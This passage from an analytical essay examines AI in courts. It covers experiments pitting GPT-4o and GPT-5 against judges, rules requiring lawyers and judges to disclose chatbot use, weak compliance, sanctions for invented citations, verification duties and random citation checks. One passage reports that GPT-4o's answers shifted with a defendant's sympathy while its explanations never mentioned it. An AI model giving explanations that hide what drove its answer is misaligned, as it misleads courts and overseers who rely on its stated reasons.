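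The Los Angeles cases show how imperfect that system can be. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted and found that 4% had defects that should have stopped the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum awarded.

Experiments that put chatbots in the judge's place strengthen the argument. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o the same test that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had given to 31 US federal judges. The task was to uphold or reverse a war crimes conviction on appeal. The researchers varied whether an earlier ruling supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed remorseful or defiant. Only the earlier ruling should have mattered legally. They ran each of the four combinations 25 times.

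When precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it in 49 of 50 runs. The judges upheld it about 65% of the time, and only about 40% of the time when the defendant was sympathetic. The defendant's character did not significantly affect GPT-4o's decisions.

GPT-4o followed precedent less closely when it pointed towards reversal. The published differences imply that the model still upheld the conviction in about 76% of those runs. The judges did so about 86% of the time, so the model followed precedent more often than they did. But Posner and Saran suspect that it generally leaned towards upholding convictions. The precedents were also persuasive, not binding, so a judge who departed from one was not necessarily making a mistake.

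The follow-up gave GPT-5, a newer model, a more ordinary problem. It had to decide whether Nebraska or Kansas law applied to a passenger with $750,000 in pain-and-suffering damages from a car accident. Nebraska doesn't limit such damages, while Kansas caps them at $250,000. GPT-5 chose the legally expected answer every time, while 61 federal judges did so in 52% of cases. Some versions of the problem used a flexible legal standard, and Posner and Saran accept that a judge may have used discretion legitimately in those versions.

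Posner and Saran do not conclude from the war crimes test that GPT-4o is the better judge. Its decisions were much like those of law students in the same experiment, and few people would replace experienced judges with students. Posner and Saran also think a judge's willingness to depart from a rule that leads to a bad result can be a strength. They can imagine AI deciding minor disputes under mechanical rules, with human judges reviewing the decisions.

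The experiments show that a chatbot's involvement does not by itself make a ruling worse. But the researchers gave the models the case materials and the relevant law, so the models did not have to find precedents from memory, the task ChatGPT got wrong for Schwartz. No human reviewed the models' drafts, so the experiments did not test whether a judge would catch a bad one. The researchers also knew the model, the settings and every prompt, information that others lack when a judge uses a chatbot in secret.

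The war crimes test also shows why those details matter. The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so the model worked from its own summaries. Posner and Saran think these probably left out the subtle signs of the defendant's character, because some newer models that read the full text did respond to them. The defendant's character was irrelevant, but summarizing could also remove a relevant fact.

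Written reasons have never fully explained how judges decide. None of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their written explanations, although it had apparently influenced them. Opponents of recording can cite this finding, since it may seem unfair to demand a complete account only from judges who use a chatbot. However, saving a prompt takes seconds, and there is no equivalent way to record a judge's feelings about a defendant.

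The prompt can also show an influence that is not apparent from the answer. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, its answers began to vary with how sympathetic the defendant was, but its explanations still did not mention sympathy.

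## Disclosure rules and what they have achieved

Some courts now require people to disclose chatbot use, because nobody can reconstruct a chatbot's part in a document without first knowing that one was used. Canada's Federal Court has required disclosure since late 2023. In 2024 it received almost 28,000 filings, and "only three or four" declared any AI use, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. Most other courts have chosen different rules for lawyers, and few require their own judges to declare anything.

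### Rules for lawyers and litigants

US judges have issued more than 100 orders on AI in court filings, according to a count that Cheong and colleagues cite. Courts around the world have taken five approaches: requiring people to declare AI use, requiring them to certify that they checked the document, reserving the right to ask about AI use, banning AI, or relying on lawyers' existing duties.

The Canadian Federal Court's notice *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Proceedings* (2024) requires any document with AI-generated content to include a declaration in its first paragraph. The declaration can name the paragraphs concerned. The duty applies when the AI's role "resembles that of a co-author", so someone who asks a chatbot to criticise a draft and then makes the changes by hand need not declare it.

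Some US judges want filers both to disclose their use of AI and to certify that they have checked their work. José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, tells filers to identify the AI-generated portions, name the tools and certify that they have checked every citation (Martinson, 2025, *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*).

Several US courts have recently preferred to have filers certify or verify their documents without declaring AI use. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since 1 June, says that people "should not be required" to disclose AI use when they file. It offers judges an optional model rule under which anyone who signs a document prepared with AI certifies that they have reviewed it carefully and that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious"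 content.

Texas plans to require a similar promise for every filing, whether or not anyone used AI. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), the signer confirms that they have verified that the citations, quotations and holdings "are not fabricated". The court expected the rule to take effect on 1 October, but its *Rules Advisories* still listed only the preliminary version in early September. Demir notes that the State Bar of California has proposed amending its rule on honesty towards courts to include a duty to verify citations.

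Other courts have already adopted verification duties. Connecticut's judges did so in June 2026 and threatened sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required human review of all filings that use AI. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls the move unprecedented. The Fifth Circuit proposed a similar certificate in 2023 (reproduced in The Texas Lawbook) but dropped the idea in 2024.

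In New Zealand, lawyers need not disclose AI use unless the court or tribunal asks, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*. Singapore has the same rule. The Federal Court of Australia's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Practice Note (GPN-AI)* (2026) requires people to declare AI use in certain circumstances and lets the court order disclosure in others, according to Piper Alderman's *The Federal Court's New Practice Note*.

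Complete bans are rare. In 2023 Michael Newman, a federal judge in Ohio, banned the use of AI in preparing any filing. He exempted legal databases such as Westlaw, which now include generative AI. New South Wales has a narrower ban on using generative AI to write the content of affidavits or witness statements. In June 2025 the chief justice of Texas said a ban across the state's courts was "on the table", according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Chief Justice Open to Banning AI Across State Courts* (2025). A year later his court proposed the verification rule instead.

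England relies mainly on existing duties. Under its guidance, lawyers who use AI responsibly need not mention it, though this depends on context. The federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, also plan no special orders on AI. One of them, Leonie Brinkema, has said that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions, Baker Botts reports.

### Rules for judges and officials

Courts generally ask less of their own judges:

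| Court system | Lawyers and parties | Judges |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Canada | Declare AI-generated content in the first paragraph | No declaration in individual cases; the court promises public consultation before using AI in judgments |
| New Zealand | Disclose if the court asks | No need to disclose |
| England and Wales | Usually no need to mention responsible use | No need to describe research or preparation |
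| New York | No disclosure on filing; a judge may require certified review | Use approved programs, review the output and take training |
| US federal courts | Depends on the court and judge | Consider whether to disclose, under the interim guidance |

In New Zealand and England, neither lawyers nor judges routinely have to disclose AI use. A New Zealand judge who suspects that a lawyer used a chatbot can ask, and the lawyer must answer, but the lawyer has no matching right to question the judge.

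California's rule 10.430 requires every court that permits generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by court staff, and by judges when they are not deciding cases. The policy need only require a label on works for the public that consist entirely of AI output, so adding a single human sentence could remove the duty. A separate standard covers judges' decisions, but it only advises judges to consider disclosure.

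Canada's Federal Court discloses some of its own AI use, but in general terms. Its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court’s Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that AI tools help the specialists who translate its decisions. The court also promises to authorise external audits of any AI-assisted data processing it adopts. A litigant still can't learn from the document whether a clerk consulted ChatGPT about her case.

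A few jurisdictions have stricter rules or guidelines for judges. Colombia requires them to record the tool and the prompts they use. Guidelines by a South Korean research society for judges call for "appropriate and sufficient information" about AI use that significantly affects a criminal defendant's rights. In India, the High Court of Kerala tells courts to record every use of AI and how a person verified the result. An auditor could later use that record to check how a court used AI, even if the parties never see it.

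UNESCO published non-binding guidelines for courts in December 2025, with 15 principles, up from 13 in the 2024 draft. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes them as a reference point for national and local rules, although a strong majority of respondents to UNESCO's survey had wanted mandatory rules. Under the draft, courts were to disclose key information about their AI systems proactively, but this would not reveal a clerk's private use of a chatbot.

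Rules for officials outside the courts are patchier, and compliance appears to have been poor in the city of Everett and in the British and Swedish parliaments.

### How many people declare their use

The Canadian figures are the best evidence on compliance, because the court has a clear rule and has counted the declarations. By late 2024 the court considered compliance almost non-existent, and its judges had started explaining the rule on YouTube, according to Law360 Canada's *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. The Canadian Bar Association's *Federal Courts Bench and Bar Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025) record only four or five declarations at the last check. More than half of those at a recent meeting on immigration law had said they used AI.

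Paul Crampton, then the court's chief justice, saw three possible explanations: lawyers weren't using AI to draft submissions, didn't know about the rule, or were ignoring it. Given the show of hands, the first can't be the whole explanation, although a lawyer can use AI at work without putting its text in a filing. Some lawyers were also unsure when the rule applied. At the same meeting with the court, an intellectual property lawyer asked when a declaration was required and learned that it was mainly when AI drafts paragraphs about the evidence or case law. According to the minutes, new uses keep making it less clear when the rule applies.

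Shah and Levy's detector flagged 3.5% of US federal complaints from 2024. If the same share of the Canadian filings contained AI text, there were about 980 such filings, and four declarations would mean that about 0.4% of users complied. The two courts receive different kinds of documents, so the estimate could be far off. But even if the number of filings with AI text was a tenth of that, only about 4% of users complied.

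No other court appears to have published such a count, not even in Colombia, where judges have had to record their AI use since December 2024.

### Whether the rules reduce false citations

Nobody appears to have measured whether invented citations became rarer where an order applied. Martinson found in July 2025 that lawyers were still filing them, although dozens of federal judges had issued orders. The orders do not stop everyone, but there might have been even more invented citations without them.

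US federal courts are a good place to test whether judges' AI orders work, because they usually assign new cases to judges at random and judges in the same courthouse often have different AI rules. Researchers could compare lawyers' filings before judges with and without an order. They would have to check the citations themselves instead of counting the cases in Charlotin's database, because a judge who cares enough to issue an order probably also looks harder for violations.

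### Penalties for silence

The best-known penalty for undeclared use came in *Hussein v. Canada*. An immigration lawyer cited two invented cases and revealed his AI use only after the court issued four directions. According to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*, Associate Judge Moore called AI "a perfectly valid tool" but said its use "must be declared". She found that the lawyer's silence amounted to an attempt to mislead the court.

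In June 2025 she ordered him to pay C$100 personally. This was the court's first personal costs order for undeclared chatbot use, according to *CJ Crampton says Federal Court 'won't hesitate' to impose costs on lawyers* (Schmitz, 2025). Crampton called the order a signal and said larger awards or contempt proceedings could follow.

In another Canadian case, against the railway company CN, Associate Judge Kathleen Ring inferred undeclared AI use from citations to nonexistent cases. According to Canadian Lawyer, she called AI the "only logical reason" for the errors. In both cases, false citations revealed the AI use. There seems to be no published case in which a court punished someone for failing to declare AI use in an otherwise accurate document. Such a case would be hard to bring because the court would need a confession, a leaked conversation or detection software, and such software is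 not reliable enough to prove what one person did.

No disclosure rule appears to have revealed a judge's chatbot use either. Padilla published his chatbot conversation almost two years before Colombia's guidelines. Neals and Wingate answered a senator, and Richeri left a chatbot's reply in his judgment. In March 2026 Anthony Porcelli, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, volunteered at a legal conference that he had recently used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026).

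### What an admission costs

People who admit to using AI have reason to expect to be trusted less. *The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments with more than 5,000 participants, who consistently trusted people less if they disclosed AI use. Trust fell by about 16% when a professor disclosed using AI for grading, 18% when a company disclosed it in advertising, and 20% when a graphic designer did. Softer wording did not remove the effect, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell even further when somebody else exposed the use.

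The evidence on judges is thinner. Zhang and Xu summarise an experiment by Fine and others in which 1,800 participants significantly preferred judges who relied on their own expertise over judges helped by AI. Zhang and Xu do not say how large the difference was. They also list a fall in trust in the judicial system to 35%, but that figure apparently comes from a separate survey of 1,000 adults, so it does not measure the effect of a judge disclosing AI use.

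A small trial at Canada's Federal Court suggests that some AI work compares well with law clerks' work when judges aren't told which is which. The court had AI and clerks each write memos on the same topics, then asked several judges to guess which were which. Crampton said the judges thought the AI memo was better in almost a quarter of cases. The trial did not test whether they would have rated those memos lower if they had known AI wrote them.

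These findings help explain why so few people declare their chatbot use. Suppose a lawyer would lose twice as much trust by being exposed as by admitting to it. Staying silent is then the safer choice whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. That chance is close to zero for a lawyer who has checked every citation. A careless lawyer is more likely to be exposed, but declaring it would give the other side a reason to look for the errors.

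The Canadian court promises not to hold a declaration of chatbot use against anyone, but this promise covers only its judges. An opponent may still use the declaration to attack the document, and a client may ask why the bill is so high. A fine of C$100 for not disclosing gives people almost no extra reason to do so.

For judges, a declaration can also give the losing party an argument on appeal, or prompt a constitutional review, as Padilla's did.

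### The case for and against disclosure

Crampton's main argument is that a declaration shows the other side which passages AI wrote, so they can check them more carefully. Lawyers normally assume that a case cited by another lawyer exists and that the lawyer has described it accurately. The Canadian notice also appeals to fairness, because a single declaration rule treats lawyers and people representing themselves alike, even though only lawyers owe the court special duties.

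New York's advisory committee of judges, lawyers and academics rejected compulsory disclosure for filings. The committee argues in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) that there is no reason to disclose AI use if the signer has reviewed the document properly. But the other side cannot know whether the signer did, which is the reason for wanting a declaration.

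A better objection is that declarations may direct judges' attention to the wrong filings. People who read and follow the court's notices are probably also more likely than average to check citations. If so, judges who concentrate on declared filings will check the more careful users and miss the careless ones who declared nothing. They would also check very few filings, since there were only four declarations in 28,000.

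The scope of the rules is also hard to define. One public defender told Cheong and colleagues that disclosure orders were "vague and unenforceable" because people disagree about whether generative AI includes autocorrect. A standing order by Judge Vernon Broderick in New York has separate requirements for "preparation" and "drafting" but exempts research. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks such orders, could say only what this wording "could indicate". A lawyer who asks a research tool a question and pastes part of its answer into a brief has arguably used it for research, preparation and drafting.

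Unclear rules can lead to disputes unrelated to the case. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook made this objection to the Fifth Circuit's proposal, which it considered largely redundant. Opposing lawyers could argue about whether someone had used AI even if every citation was correct. The New York committee also worried that a patchwork of orders would discourage people without lawyers from using tools that might help them.

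As AI spreads into ordinary legal software, general declarations will become less informative. If nine in ten briefs include one, a judge with time to check only two won't know which to choose. The Canadian rule partly avoids this problem because declarations can identify particular paragraphs, but lawyers would then have to track where each sentence came from.

Most of these objections are stronger for filings than for rulings. An opponent can check a brief's citations without knowing whether a chatbot wrote it, but a party who doesn't know that the judge relied on a chatbot's summary cannot ask to see it. Disclosure would therefore be most useful in rulings, where courts require it least.

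Judges are also fewer than lawyers, and they work for an institution that can train them and define the terms. The damage to public trust may be greater, though, and a duty to reveal every preliminary question could expose deliberations that the law keeps secret. A short statement that a chatbot summarised the evidence would reveal much less than Padilla did.

### Verification duties

A duty to verify makes it unnecessary to establish who used AI. The proposed Texas rule is particularly strict about fabricated citations. The signer promises without qualification that there are none, but promises only "to the best of the signer's knowledge" that the filing is not groundless. As written, the rule would let a judge find a violation without deciding whether the lawyer knew that a case was fake, a question that took up much of the ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*.

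The Texas rule also has limits. Courts must presume good faith, and they must try a lesser penalty, or explain why it would not be enough, before striking out a document or dismissing a case. The rule is not meant to cover disputes about how to interpret a real case. It would apply to a made-up holding, but a lawyer accused of misattributing a real case could reply that she had interpreted it differently.

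The main weakness of rules requiring verification is that lawyers already had that duty, and those in *Withers* ignored it. An explicit rule may do more for people without lawyers, who may not know that chatbots invent cases. But Williams knows of no research on whether these people can judge the quality of AI-generated legal writing. He argues that New York's rules make those least able to evaluate AI responsible for doing so, and notes that legal aid programmes there are told to track their own error rates.

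### Logging on approved tools

Employers can record chatbot use without relying on users to disclose it. New York's interim policy of October 2025 allows judges and court staff to use only approved generative AI programs for court work, even on their own devices. The first approved list included ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which more than 200 judges and employees were testing in late 2025. If an approved program stores the prompts, an investigator can later see what a judge asked.

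The policy approves two general-purpose AI programs but calls such programs unsuitable for legal research and writing. A log would at least make it possible to check whether staff followed that advice. Some Canadian law firms have also begun to internally track AI use in research and drafting, according to the minutes of the meeting with the Federal Court.

Logging doesn't capture chatbot use through private accounts, though people are less tempted to open one when the approved tool is good and easy to use. A log also doesn't help outsiders unless someone is allowed to inspect it.

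### Random citation checks

Courts could also check a random sample of citations, which does not depend on honest disclosure or a definition of AI. Suppose a brief with 20 citations includes two invented cases. A clerk who looks up five citations at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one invented case. Looking up ten raises the chance to 76%.

Alternatively, a court could check every citation in 5% of its filings. A lawyer who submitted 20 documents with invented cases in a year would then have a 64% chance of having at least one checked. That would be a much more credible threat than a rule that depends on self-reporting.

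A 5% sample of 28,000 filings a year is 1,400 documents. Looking up 20 citations in each, at three minutes per citation, would take 1,400 hours, less than one full-time job. Many filings cite fewer cases, but reading a case to see whether it supports the argument takes far longer than three minutes. Canada's Federal Court has had to let temporary staff go, so it may find it difficult to add even one post.

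Software could reduce the work. Most of the models Demir tested cost less than ten cents per 1,000 questions. The number of wrong citations halved when he accepted the best chatbot's answer only if a second type of model agreed. However, his test was multiple-choice, and GPT-5 raised many false alarms in a more realistic test by Liu and colleagues, so a person would still have to review the results before accusing anyone.

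No court appears to have tried random checks on a large scale. A court that did would also learn how common false citations are and whether they become rarer after a new rule. It could run the same checks on its own draft rulings without asking any judge about chatbots. Random checks would have had a good chance of stopping the order in *Payne*, but they would not catch a ruling whose only fault is an omission.
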